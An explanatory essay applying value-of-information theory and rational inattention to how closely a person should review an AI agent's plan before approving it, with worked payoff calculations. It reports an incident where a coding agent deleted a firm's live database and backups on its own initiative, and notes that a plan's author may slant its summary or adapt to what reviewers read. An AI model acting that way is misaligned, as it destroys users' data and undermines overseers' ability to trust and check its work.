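# How much of an AI's plan to read before approving it: value of information and rational inattention

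## What a plan reviewer decides, and why reading has a price

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, choosing the steps itself and acting on files, websites or databases. Many agents now write a plan first and wait for a person to approve it. Two theories of decision-making bear on how much of the plan that person should read: value-of-information analysis, which statisticians and engineers built in the 1960s, and rational inattention, which economists have developed since 2003. Both concern people who must act under uncertainty and could first spend time, effort or money to learn more, though neither is about AI.

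Suppose a firm wants to move its customer records to a new database. One evening an AI agent submits a plan to copy the records, convert them to the new format, check the copy, connect the firm's applications to the new database and delete the old one, all before the office opens. The plan is forty pages long, with the conversion scripts attached, and one person must approve or reject it by ten o'clock. If one of the scripts silently drops every customer with an accent in their name, the firm probably won't find out until the old database is gone. Reading everything would take most of the night and leave too little time for the move, but approving the plan unread would make the approval a formality.

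The reviewer approves or rejects the plan, and this decision is the verdict. A plan is flawed if the reviewer would reject it knowing everything about it, and sound otherwise. A plan with a clumsy script is still sound if the script converts every record correctly. The reviewer can mistakenly approve a flawed plan (a miss) or reject a sound one (a false rejection). Sending the plan back for changes counts as a rejection because the agent then has to submit a new plan.

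### Where people approve AI plans

Programmers encounter this arrangement most often. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lists four coding tools with a "plan mode": Claude Code, the agent mode of VSCode, Cursor and Cline. In this mode, the programmer and the agent work out a plan before the agent starts, so the programmer can see the intended edits and catch wrong assumptions early. The same researchers, who work at Microsoft, built a plan mode for spreadsheets, and Microsoft has since released one in Excel Copilot.

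Their example is a household budget. A user asks for one, and the agent asks about income and time period, then presents a plan in steps. She deletes a category for debt payments that she does not need and asks for a chart. She lets the agent carry out the first four steps, looks at the result, and approves the rest. Until she gives approval, the planning agent can read her workbook but cannot change it. Partial approval is still unusual. As of June 2026, according to Kumar and colleagues, most popular tools with a plan mode did not offer it. It would also help less with the database, where the damaging step may be impossible to undo.

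In the spreadsheet tool, the researchers instructed the agent to write at most seven steps, one sentence each, and to leave out low-level details. A user can read such a plan in a minute, but these instructions also limit how much anyone can learn from it. A seven-step version of the migration plan would include the step "convert the records to the new format" but not the script for that step, which drops accented names.

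Kumar and colleagues mention another tool, by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, in which the agent proposes a plan and the user can revise it over several rounds before execution. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has the same feature, called co-planning. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a more ambitious arrangement called an open agency, in which separate AI systems write, judge and execute plans, and people decide which plan goes ahead. Drexler's scheme is a proposal for organising powerful AI, while the plan modes are products in daily use. In each case, somebody has to decide on a plan they did not write and may not fully understand.

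### State, prior, signal and payoff

Both theories describe the reviewer's position with the same few ideas. One is the state of the world, which is everything the decision depends on that the reviewer does not know. In the migration, this includes many facts about scripts, old record formats and server load. The verdict depends only on whether those facts make the plan flawed or sound, so the state can be treated as having just these two values.

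The prior is the probability the reviewer assigns to the plan being flawed before reading further. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the firm has records of 200 earlier migration plans from the same agent, 10 of which turned out to be flawed. If the reviewer knows nothing else about tonight's plan, the prior is 10 in 200, or 5%.

Now the reviewer spends ten minutes on the pages about rollback, the procedure for restoring the old database if something goes wrong. Whether they find a gap in the procedure is a signal, which is the result the reviewer gets from a reading, a summary or a check, correct or not. A signal can make a flawed plan look sound or a sound plan look flawed. In the firm's file, the same ten-minute reading turned up a gap in 8 of the 10 flawed plans, but also in 19 of the 190 sound ones.

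If the reviewer finds a gap tonight, the plan belongs with the 27 earlier plans that had one. Of those, 8 were flawed, so the probability of a flaw is now 8 in 27, or about 30%. If the reviewer finds no gap, the plan belongs with the other 173, of which 2 were flawed, and the probability falls to a little over 1%. The probability after the signal is the posterior. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer without the counting:

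P(flawed | gap) = P(gap | flawed) × P(flawed) / P(gap) = 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

The vertical bar means "given", and 0.135 is the share of all plans, flawed or sound, in which the reading finds a gap (27 in 200). A plan with a gap is still more likely to be sound than flawed, because the agent submits so many more sound plans. People often mistake the 8 in 10 for the answer and conclude that a plan with a gap is 80% likely to be flawed.

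Whether to approve a plan with a 30% chance of a flaw depends on what is at stake. Suppose that approving a sound plan gains the firm 100, approving a flawed one loses it 900, and rejecting leaves things as they are, at 0. The unit can be money, hours of work, or anything else that can measure both gains and losses. The expected payoff of a verdict is the average of its payoffs over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. If the firm had approved all 200 earlier plans unread, it would have gained 190 times 100 and lost 10 times 900, an average gain of 50 per plan, so approving unread is better than rejecting. Among the 27 plans with a gap, the same calculation gives an average loss of about 196 per plan, so rejecting is better, even though most of those plans were sound. Ten minutes of reading can therefore reverse the verdict. The two theories address whether the reviewer should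 spend those ten minutes.

### The value of information

The first of them grew out of statistics for business. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) analysed decisions in which the state of the world is uncertain but an experiment can reveal more about it. They separated two problems that statisticians had tended to combine, which were choosing an action after seeing the results and choosing which experiment, if any, to run beforehand. For the second problem they defined the value of perfect information, the value of sample information, and the value of a sample minus its cost. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that Robert Schlaifer, a scholar of classical Greek who had never studied statistics, took over the statistics course at Harvard Business School and rebuilt the subject around managers' decisions. For their students, Howard Raiffa drew each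 problem as a tree with four moves. The decision maker chooses an experiment, chance produces a result, the decision maker chooses an action, and the true state is revealed. A plan review follows the same sequence. The reviewer chooses what to read, sees what it shows, gives a verdict, and later learns whether the plan was sound.

In "Information Value Theory" (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984), Ronald Howard asked how much a company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity. In his example, a company bidding for a contract knows neither what the work will cost nor how low its cheapest competitor will bid. Knowing the competitor's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Howard explained that the company can do more with knowledge of the competitor's bid, because that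 bid directly determines whether the company wins the contract. Similarly, the page a reviewer knows least about may be one that could not change their verdict. Howard also remarked that real sources fall short of the clairvoyant, sometimes by chance and sometimes through "incompetence or mendacity or both", which matters when the plan's author is also the source of information about it.

All this depends on the reviewer having a prior, and few reviewers have 200 earlier plans on file, so most have to rely on judgement. Many statisticians of the 1950s refused to use probabilities based on judgement, and Raiffa describes himself as a "closet subjectivist" among colleagues at Columbia who were violently opposed to them. He and Schlaifer then collected such probabilities from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily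 but were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half of the time contained it only about a third of the time. A reviewer who puts the chance of a flaw at 5% on instinct should therefore treat the figure as uncertain and check it against the record. The reviewer still needs a prior, because approving an unread plan already means acting as if a flaw were unlikely.

### Rational inattention

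Raiffa and Schlaifer conceded that reasonable people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough, much more than they optimise, and they recommended formal analysis only where the decision maker expects it to be worthwhile. The word "satisfice" comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who also argued that attention is the scarce resource when information is abundant. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Simon compared information to rabbits. His neighbours had bought a pair, which multiplied, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information likewise uses up the attention of those who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints the passage.

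Simon concluded that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He asked his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them if they included the time spent reading it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes another of his examples, which is closer to the plan reviewer's situation. A foreign office found that its teletype machines fell behind when a lot was happening in the world, so it replaced them with much faster printers. Nobody seems to have asked whether the officials who read the messages, including the foreign minister, could cope with the greater volume. An agent that attaches every script to its plan for the sake of openness repeats the mistake, since it can produce forty pages in minutes and the reviewer needs hours to read them. Martin Shubik, an economist on the same panel, added that it is easy to swindle unwary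 readers of company accounts by giving them details and footnotes that they do not understand.

Three decades later Christopher Sims, then at Princeton, turned the scarcity of attention into a formal theory. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) treats a person as a communication channel of limited capacity, as the engineer Claude Shannon defined the term in 1948. That capacity limits how closely the person's actions can track what there is to observe. Sims was interested in why prices and spending respond slowly to news, and most of the early applications were in macroeconomics.

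Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the research that followed. In their general model, a person starts with a prior about the state and chooses what to pay attention to, knowing what decision lies ahead. The person then receives a signal, bears the cost of processing it, forms a posterior and acts. Sims had set a fixed limit on how much information the person could process. The review mostly replaces that limit with an attention cost for each unit processed, which makes it possible to ask how much attention a decision deserves. People in this model make mistakes, but they partly choose which ones. One of the review's standard examples is an employer who must accept or reject a job applicant of unknown quality, which has the same form as a reviewer's decision about a plan.

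### What separates the two theories

Value-of-information analysis estimates the value of a piece of information specified in advance, such as what a reviewer would learn from ten minutes on the rollback pages or a trial run on a copy of the database. Raiffa and Schlaifer let the decision maker compare several experiments, but only from a list drawn up at the outset. Rational inattention needs no list. The person may take in any signal, of any form and precision, and gives up only the attention needed to process it. Under Sims's hypothesis, as *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) puts it, the person ends up with the signal "of most value to her" among all those that carry no more information than it does. The reviewer of a migration plan can use value-of-information analysis to decide whether the rollback pages are worth ten minutes, and rational inattention to consider what would be most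 useful to learn in that time.

Rational inattention is the more general theory because it lets the reviewer choose any signal, but that freedom is also the main reason to doubt it. In real plans, equally informative signals can take different amounts of time to read. One fatal fact may be stated in a single line, while another may emerge only from comparing three scripts. Value-of-information analysis is easier to apply because the reviewer can attach times and probabilities to actual pages, but it covers only the readings someone has thought to list. A reviewer can use rational inattention to decide what to look for, and value-of-information analysis to check whether a particular way of looking for it is worth the time.

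### The reviewer's questions

Before opening the database migration plan, the reviewer has to decide how likely a flaw must be for rejection to be the better verdict, and how much reading further could improve on a verdict given now. They also have to decide whether a summary is enough, since several detailed plans could fit the same summary and some of them may be flawed. If they decide to read the plan, they must choose how much attention to give it and which parts to focus on. Other plans may be waiting, and time spent on this one is time taken from them.

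The discussion so far has treated the plan as a neutral document, but the agent that wrote it may also have written the summary. If that agent stands to gain from approval, the reviewer has to judge how much the summary is worth. Tired reviewers with a deadline also may not behave as the models assume. The firm therefore needs a way to find out whether its reviewers catch flawed plans, preferably before they approve one that would delete the old database.

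## Setting the approval threshold and pricing further reading

The payoffs in the migration example (100 for approving a sound plan, −900 for approving a flawed one, 0 for rejecting) determine how likely a flaw must be before the reviewer should reject. If p is the probability that the plan is flawed, approving it has an expected payoff of

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1000p

which is above 0 as long as p is below 10%. That 10% is the approval threshold. For any gain G and loss L, the same step gives

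approval threshold = G / (G + L)

Only the ratio of the two payoffs matters, so the reviewer can measure both in money or both in hours. If the old database held the only copy of the firm's tax records, and the loss were 9,900, the threshold would be 1%, and the reviewer should reject a plan with a 5% chance of a flaw.

Physicians have used the same formula since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In plan review, a flaw corresponds to the disease and rejection to the treatment, so B is the 900 saved by rejecting a flawed plan and H is the 100 forgone by rejecting a sound one. The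 threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10% again. A reviewer who cannot put a figure on either payoff can still use this formula if they can say how many sound plans they would reject to stop one flawed one. If the answer is nine, their threshold is 10%.

People will set different thresholds. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine them in medicine, and says they vary with how ill the patient is and how each clinician weighs risks and benefits. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A firm should therefore settle the payoffs before a plan arrives. A reviewer who sets them with half the plan unread has a reason to underestimate the loss from approving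 a bad plan, because a small loss would justify skipping the rest.

Rejection is rarely worth exactly 0, either. If the firm must pay 50 to keep the old database running for another month, approving is better when 100 − 1000p is above −50, so the threshold rises to 15%.

### Estimating the prior

From the firm's 200 earlier plans, a reviewer who knew nothing else about tonight's plan would set the prior that it is flawed at 5%. Suppose 150 of those plans moved customer records, as tonight's does, and 6 of the 150 were flawed. The prior is then 6 in 150, or 4%. At that prior, approval is the better verdict unless the loss from a flawed plan exceeds 2,400, so a reviewer who is unsure whether the loss is 900 or 1,500 does not need to settle which.

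A shorter record would be much less useful. The usual 95% interval for 6 flaws in 150 plans runs from about 2% to 8.5%, entirely below the threshold. For 1 flaw in 20 plans, it runs from about 1% to 24%, which includes rates on both sides of the threshold. A clean record can also mislead, since an agent that gets one plan in ten wrong still has about a 12% chance of producing 20 sound plans in a row.

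The vendor may also have replaced the agent's underlying model since the recorded plans were written. If so, the reviewer can give the old plans less weight, for example by counting ten of them as one. The 150 plans with 6 flaws then count as 15 plans with 0.6 of a flaw. If one of the new version's first five plans turns out flawed, the prior becomes 1.6 in 20, or 8%, compared with 4.5% if the old record is not discounted. How heavily to discount, if at all, is a judgement.

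Setting a prior is harder for unusual plans, because there may be no similar ones to count. The stakes can help the reviewer choose a comparison, since a plan that deletes the only copy of something belongs with other plans that can't be undone, even if there are few of them. But the size of the loss belongs in the payoffs, and a reviewer who also raises the prior because failure would be terrible counts the loss twice.

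Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the same outcome that treatment should prevent. A reviewer who double counts can judge a plan safer than it is. Suppose that half of all flawed plans do 1,800 of damage and the other half do none because someone notices the flaw in time. The average loss from a flawed plan is 900, so a 4% chance of a flaw gives an expected loss of 36. A reviewer who reasons that only 2% of plans do damage, and multiplies that by 900, gets 18. This is too low because the 900 already accounts for the flaws that do no damage, so the 2% should be multiplied by 1,800.

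### What certainty would be worth

Suppose a clairvoyant, like the one in Ronald Howard's bidding example, could tell the reviewer whether tonight's plan is flawed. Approving the plan unread has an expected payoff of 96 − 36 = 60. With that information, the reviewer would approve the plan in the 96% of cases where it is sound and reject it otherwise, for an expected payoff of 96. The difference, 36, is the value of perfect information.

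It depends on the prior in a simple way. Below the threshold the reviewer would approve unread, so certainty helps only if the plan turns out flawed, and then it saves 900. Above the threshold the reviewer would reject unread, so certainty helps only if the plan turns out sound, and then it gains 100. Hence

value of perfect information = 900p, if p is at most 10%

value of perfect information = 100 × (1 − p), if p is at least 10%

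The value rises steeply from 0 to a peak of 90 at the threshold, where the reviewer is indifferent between approving and rejecting, and then falls slowly back to 0. With other payoffs, the peak is GL / (G + L), still at the threshold.

Reading tonight's plan can be worth at most 36. If an hour of the reviewer's evening costs the firm 12, reading for more than three hours would cost more than it could be worth. A full reading would take most of the night, so the reviewer can rule it out before opening the file.

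### Pricing a reading that can be wrong

Suppose five minutes spent reading the step that checks the copied records turns up a problem in 60% of flawed plans and, by mistake, in 5% of sound ones. The reviewer rejects the plan if a problem turns up and approves it otherwise. Of every 1,000 plans like tonight's, 40 are flawed and 960 are sound. The reviewer rejects 24 of the 40 flawed plans, which saves 24 × 900 = 21,600, and 48 of the 960 sound ones, which forgoes 48 × 100 = 4,800. The net gain is 16,800, or 16.8 per plan, a little under half the value of perfect information. Five minutes of reading costs the firm 1, so it is well worth doing.

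For a reading that catches a share c of flawed plans and raises a false alarm on a share f of sound ones, the value below the threshold is

p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × G

Above the threshold, where the reviewer would otherwise reject, the reading helps by clearing sound plans and does harm by clearing flawed ones:

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × G − p × (1 − c) × L

When the formula gives a negative number, the reviewer does better to ignore the result of reading, so the value is 0. With c = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the formula below the threshold is 540p − 5(1 − p), which is negative when p is less than 5/545, or about 0.9%. Above the threshold it is 95(1 − p) − 360p, which is negative when p is more than 95/455, or about 21%.

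Both limits follow from Bayes' rule. At a prior of 0.9%, a plan has a 10% chance of being flawed if the reviewer finds a problem, so at any lower prior the reviewer should approve it anyway. At a prior of 21%, a plan still has a 10% chance of being flawed if the reviewer finds no problem, so at any higher prior the reviewer should reject it anyway. Five minutes of reading can therefore change the verdict only between those limits. At a prior of 4%, for example, the chance of a flaw rises to 33% if the reviewer finds a problem and falls to 1.7% otherwise.

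| Prior | Best verdict unread | Value of perfect information | Value of the five-minute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | approve | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4% | approve | 36 | 16.8 |
| 10% | either | 90 | 49.5 |
| 20% | reject | 80 | 4 |
| 30% | reject | 70 | 0 |

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same formulas for medical tests. They trace the formula for low priors to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the profit from tornado forecasts. In medicine, the lowest prior at which testing is worthwhile is called the test threshold, and the prior above which the doctor should treat without testing is called the test-treatment threshold. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies these thresholds to patients in Uganda who have HIV and may have tuberculosis. If a patient's probability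 of tuberculosis lies between the treatment threshold and the test-treatment threshold, the doctor withholds treatment after a negative result on Xpert, a tuberculosis test. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor would treat even after a negative result, so the test is unnecessary.

A reading that costs more is worth doing over a narrower range of priors. If the same result took fifty minutes, at a cost of 10, the reading would be worth doing only for priors between about 2.8% and 18.7%. Böttcher and Felder also show how to choose between two tests. The ten-minute reading of the rollback pages caught 80% of flawed plans in the firm's file and raised a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. At a 4% prior it is worth 19.2 before its cost and 17.2 after, compared with 15.8 after cost for the five-minute reading. Below a prior of about 3.2%, the five-minute reading is better, because the rollback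 reading's additional false alarms and five more minutes cost more than its additional catches save.

These accuracy figures need as much care as the prior. The 80% comes from only ten flawed plans, and a true rate of 50% could have produced it. At 50%, the rollback reading would be worth 8.4 at tonight's prior, and the five-minute reading would be the better choice. Böttcher and Felder assume that a test performs as well on the patients at hand as on those who supplied the figures, but caution that it may need to be re-evaluated or recalibrated. A new version of the agent may make different kinds of mistakes, which the old reading was never good at finding.

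### When information is worth nothing

Before subtracting its cost, a reading never has negative value, either in this example or in decisions generally. Plotted against the prior, the expected payoff of each verdict is a straight line. The reviewer takes the higher of the two lines, so the best payoff follows 100 − 1000p down to 0 at the threshold and then stays there, forming a curve that bends upward. A reading replaces the prior with several possible posteriors whose weighted average is the prior, and on such a curve the average height at the posteriors is never less than the height at the prior. In the example, the best payoff is 82.8 after a clean reading, which has a 92.8% chance, and 0 after a problem, which has a 7.2% chance, for a weighted average of 76.8. The best payoff at the prior is 60, so the reading is worth 16.8, as before. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More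 Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) uses this argument in a short proof for any finite set of states.

If every possible posterior lies on the same straight stretch, the average equals the height at the prior and the information is worth nothing. This happens when a reviewer would give the same verdict whatever the reading showed. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves a version of this result for laboratories choosing what to measure next, and gives a plainer reason why information cannot hurt, which is that anyone who has it can ignore it. Once the information has a cost, its net value can be negative.

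The statistician I. J. Good published the result in 1967, although Frank Ramsey had proved a special case some forty years earlier. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists its conditions: the information must be free, the decision must not change the probabilities of the states, and the person must later act on what they learn as they now intend to. The guarantee can also fail when others respond to someone's acquiring information, as might happen with a planner that adapts to what its reviewer reads.

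Human reviewers may find it hard to act as they intended. Suppose the prior probability of a flaw is only 0.5%, and a reviewer takes the five-minute look and finds a problem. The posterior is about 6%, so the reviewer should still approve the plan. A reviewer who always rejects plans with a visible problem gains 2.7 per plan by stopping flawed plans but loses about 5 per plan by rejecting sound ones. That reviewer would do better not to look, even if reading took no time.

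### An agent that must diagnose its own plan

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) applies value of information to an agent whose plan breaks while it is carrying it out. Suppose the new database rejects the converted records. The agent can repair the plan, write a new one, or abandon the goal and hand the problem to a person. The right choice depends on the share of the remaining steps that rely, directly or indirectly, on something broken. The migration's five steps form a chain in which each depends on the one before, so if a random step breaks, the agent must recheck three steps on average. If the steps were independent, it would have to recheck only one.

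Tewari also adds a penalty for every step that a revision changes, because people have approved the old plan and other work may rely on it. Under his assumptions, the best policy is again a threshold. Up to a certain depth of damage, the agent should repair the plan it has. Beyond that depth it should write a new one, or give up if a new one would gain too little. If the penalty is high enough, repairing is better than replanning at every depth.

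Measuring the depth takes time and computation, so the agent faces the reviewer's question about further reading. Tewari's formula for the value of diagnosis is

E[max(R(d), F)] − max(E[R(d)], F)

where R(d) is the payoff from repairing damage of depth d, F is the payoff from the better of replanning and abandoning, and E is the average over the depths that the agent thinks possible. The left-hand term is what the agent expects if it measures before choosing, and the right-hand term what it expects if it chooses blind. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if and only if one action is almost certainly best. Many agents replan after every disruption by convention. The formula justifies that habit where damage is predictably deep and a fresh plan is worth more than giving up.

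Greater uncertainty about the depth need not make diagnosis more valuable. When Tewari spread the agent's beliefs evenly around the threshold and widened them, the value of diagnosis never fell while the beliefs stayed within the possible range, from damage to none of the plan to damage to all of it. Once the beliefs reached one of those limits, further widening added probability only on the other side, where the agent's choice without diagnosis was already right. In 375 of 400 such cases, the value did not rise steadily with the spread. Similarly, the migration reviewer is most uncertain whether the plan is flawed at a prior of 50%, where certainty is worth 50, but certainty is worth 90 at a prior of 10%.

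Tewari proves these results for a model and checks them by computer on the same model, not on working agents. He works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the themes he discusses. The zero-value condition follows from the general theorem and is safe to rely on. The policy for repairing and replanning depends on assumptions about costs that nobody has yet measured in a deployed agent. Tewari does find it broadly consistent with a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, in which no fixed strategy was best in every case.

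### Why a risk rating cannot set the reading time

Many organisations would label an AI's plan "low risk" or "high risk" and let the label decide how closely someone reads it. The cutoffs behind such labels can lack a clear basis, as some in medicine do. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, many guidelines treat the chance that a blood clot will return within five years as high above 30% and low at 3% or less, but it is not clear how those figures were calculated.

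Risk bands based only on the probability of a flaw leave out the payoffs. A plan with a 2% chance of a flaw would count as low risk, but if a flaw would lose 9,900 and success would gain 100, the reviewer should reject the plan rather than approve it unread. A plan to rename some folders might count as high risk because it has a 40% chance of a flaw, but if a flaw would lose 20 and success would gain 100, the threshold is 83% and the reviewer can approve it.

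Ratings also lead reviewers to spend reading time on the wrong plans. With the migration payoffs, the five-minute reading is worth 49.5 on a plan with a 10% chance of a flaw and nothing on a plan with a 30% chance, because the reviewer would reject the riskier plan whatever the reading found. Reading the riskier plan has value only if it could lower the estimated chance of a flaw below 10%. "Read the high-risk plans most carefully" is therefore poor advice unless a careful reading could lead the reviewer to approve a sound plan they would otherwise reject.

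Agents that rely on a fixed confidence level have the same trouble. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must decide whether to ask their user a question before acting. A common method is to keep asking until the agent's stated confidence passes a set level. Their agent instead estimated how much each answer would improve its choice, and asked only if the improvement exceeded the burden on the user. One test mixed an animal guessing game, where a correct answer scored 1, with medical diagnosis, where it scored 10. With a small penalty per question, this agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the payoffs themselves, while a plan reviewer has to work them out.

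### Sending the plan back

The calculations so far assume that rejecting a plan has a payoff of 0, but a reviewer who sends a plan back for revision usually gets another plan. Suppose that the delay and second review reduce the payoff by 30, and that the agent, told only to check its work again, fixes 80% of flawed plans. Sending back a sound plan then has a payoff of 70. Sending back a flawed one has an average payoff of 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 930 = −130, because one in five still goes wrong after the delay. The expected payoff of sending a plan back is therefore 70 − 200p, so the reviewer should approve the plan when p is below 3.75%, send it back when p is between 3.75% and 35%, and reject it outright when p is higher. At 4%, sending the plan back has an expected payoff of 62, compared with 60 for approving it unread.

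The new option changes the value of reading much more than it changes the verdict. At a prior of 10%, the value of perfect information falls from 90 to 40. The value of the five-minute reading falls from 49.5 to about 4.7, since a clean result no longer moves the reviewer from rejection to approval. The value of perfect information now peaks at a prior of 35% instead of 10%, and the peak falls from 90 to 65.

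Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, shows how a new option can change the value of information, using the example of a doctor treating an injured hand. The hand may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing, and if a sprain and a break are equally likely, any information helps. An insurer then covers cautious stretching exercises, which are better than doing nothing for a break but worse for a sprain. Information that moves the doctor's beliefs only a little is now worthless, because the exercises remain the best choice. If the insurer covers surgery instead, the doctor will choose it only when confident that the bone is out of place, and information is at least as valuable as it was with only the original two options.

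A reviewer can ask for everything to be checked again without knowing anything specific about the plan, but must know something specific to ask for one named fault to be fixed. Considering only the second kind of request, suppose that a reviewer who finds a problem can name it, and that the plan then comes back sound after a delay that costs 20, whether the problem was real or a false alarm. At a 4% prior, the five-minute reading is then worth about 22.6, up from 16.8 when every problem led to outright rejection. A firm that wants its reviewers to read plans should make it easy to return one with a specific objection, and should charge for returning one without.

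De Lara shows that when a decision problem changes, every possible piece of information is sure to be worth at least as much as before only if the change amounts to adding a separate decision with its own payoff. If the firm's next three migrations will reuse tonight's rollback procedure, the same ten minutes of reading will help the reviewer judge those plans too, and a reviewer who values the reading by tonight's plan alone will read too little.

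## When a summary is enough

The agent sends a short summary with its forty-page plan, and a reviewer who does not have time to read the whole plan may decide on the summary alone. The risk depends on which detailed plans fit the summary. "Back up, then migrate overnight" fits a plan that copies the backup to another building, but it also fits one that copies the backup to the disk the migration will wipe. A reviewer who reads only the summary gives the same verdict to every plan that fits it.

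A summary is sufficient for the verdict if every plan in its group calls for the same one. If the plans differ, the reviewer gives the verdict that is better on average, and the exceptions get the wrong verdict. The expected loss from deciding on the summary is

loss = sum over the exceptions of P(exception) × cost of the wrong verdict

where P(exception) is the probability of that detailed plan given the summary. With the migration payoffs, wrongly approving a plan costs 900 and wrongly rejecting one costs 100.

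A summary is nearly enough when the expected loss from the exceptions it leaves out is smaller than the cost of reading further to find them. An exception with a probability of 0.1% and a cost of 900 adds 0.9 to that loss, which is less than the price of five minutes of the reviewer's time. One that occurs in 4% of plans but costs only 20 adds 0.8. Rare exceptions can still matter, since one with a probability of 0.1% and a cost of 90,000 adds 90.

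A vague summary is a safer basis for rejecting a plan than for approving one, because a false rejection does much less harm than a miss. Suppose the summary reads "migrate without a backup", and 3% of such plans are sound because another system happens to keep a copy. Rejecting them all gives an average loss of 3 per plan. Approving every plan in a group where 3% are flawed would give an average loss of 27 per plan.

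### The migration summary

Suppose only the backup can go wrong tonight, and the reviewer estimates from earlier plans what "back up, then migrate overnight" covers. Verifying a backup means checking that its records are complete and readable.

| Backup in the detailed plan | Probability | Payoff if approved | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| On another disk, verified | 90% | 100 | approve |
| On another disk, unverified but harmless | 6% | 100 | approve |
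| On the disk the migration wipes | 4% | −900 | reject |

The expected loss from approving based on the summary alone is 36, the full value of perfect information, because the summary contains only what the reviewer already assumed.

Distinguishing between the plans in the first two rows is worth nothing, since the reviewer should approve both. Adding a line with the backup's location is worth the full 36, because the reviewer can then approve the 96% and reject the 4%.

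The value of a line about verification depends on what the check detects, though such a line may sound more reassuring. A backup on the disk to be wiped is readable until the wipe. If every such backup passes the check, 94 of every 100 plans carry the line "backup verified", and 4 of those are flawed. The probability of a flaw in a verified plan is then about 4.3%, still below the threshold, and the unverified plans are all sound. The reviewer approves either way, so the line is worth nothing. If the agent never verifies a backup on the disk to be wiped, 4 of every 10 unverified plans are flawed. The reviewer should then reject the unverified plans, which saves 36 and forgoes 6, so the same line is worth 30.

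Something close to the third row happened in 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database with one command to its hosting provider, Railway. This also deleted the backups, because they were on the same volume, or unit of storage. Railway warns in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all of its backups." Reports differ on how much data the company recovered. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, later confirmed that he had recovered the data, while Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered. Nobody had approved a plan, because the agent deleted the volume on its own initiative while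 working on something else. But a reviewer of such a plan would have needed to know that deleting the volume would also delete its backups, which even a complete plan might have left out.

### Why no summary beats the full plan

A reader with unlimited time and attention could read the full plan, skip the summary and lose nothing. The general result behind this comes from David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which compares sources of information, called experiments. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who sees the first can match any expected losses that a person who sees the second could achieve. No one could check this for every possible decision, but Blackwell connected it to a condition that does not mention decisions: someone who sees the first result could imitate the second by adding random noise, without knowing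 anything more about the state of the world.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes the condition as

PM = Q

P and Q are tables giving the probability of each result in each state for the first and second experiments, respectively. M is a table giving the probability of turning each result of the first into each result of the second, and it must be the same in every state. Someone who knew for certain whether a plan was flawed could imitate the five-minute reading of the copy check by reporting a problem in a random 60% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones, but nobody could recover that certainty from the five-minute reading.

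In 1951 Blackwell proved that adding noise never makes an experiment more informative. For two states, as in the reviewer's case, he also proved the converse, that a less informative experiment is always a noisy version of the more informative one. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to more states, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible results.

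A summary drawn only from the plan is a noisy or reduced version of it, so it cannot be more useful than the plan for any decision, though it can be as useful for one. In the example, "back up to another building, then migrate overnight" leads to the same verdict as all forty pages, but it may be much less useful for deciding how many engineers to keep on call. The theorem does not cover a summary that adds information. If the agent mentions in its summary that a trial restore failed an hour ago, and it wrote the plan before the trial, even someone who has read every page should read the summary.

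Often neither of two partial accounts of the same plan is better for every decision. The ten-minute rollback reading catches 80% of flawed plans with 10% false alarms, and the five-minute reading catches 60% with 5%. Neither can reproduce the other's results. If the reviewer ignored a quarter of the rollback reading's alarms at random, it would also catch 60% of flawed plans, but with 7.5% false alarms. With the migration payoffs and a 4% prior, the rollback reading is worth more before counting reading time. If approving a flawed plan lost only 500, the five-minute reading would be worth more, at 7.2 against 6.4.

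### One signal for each verdict

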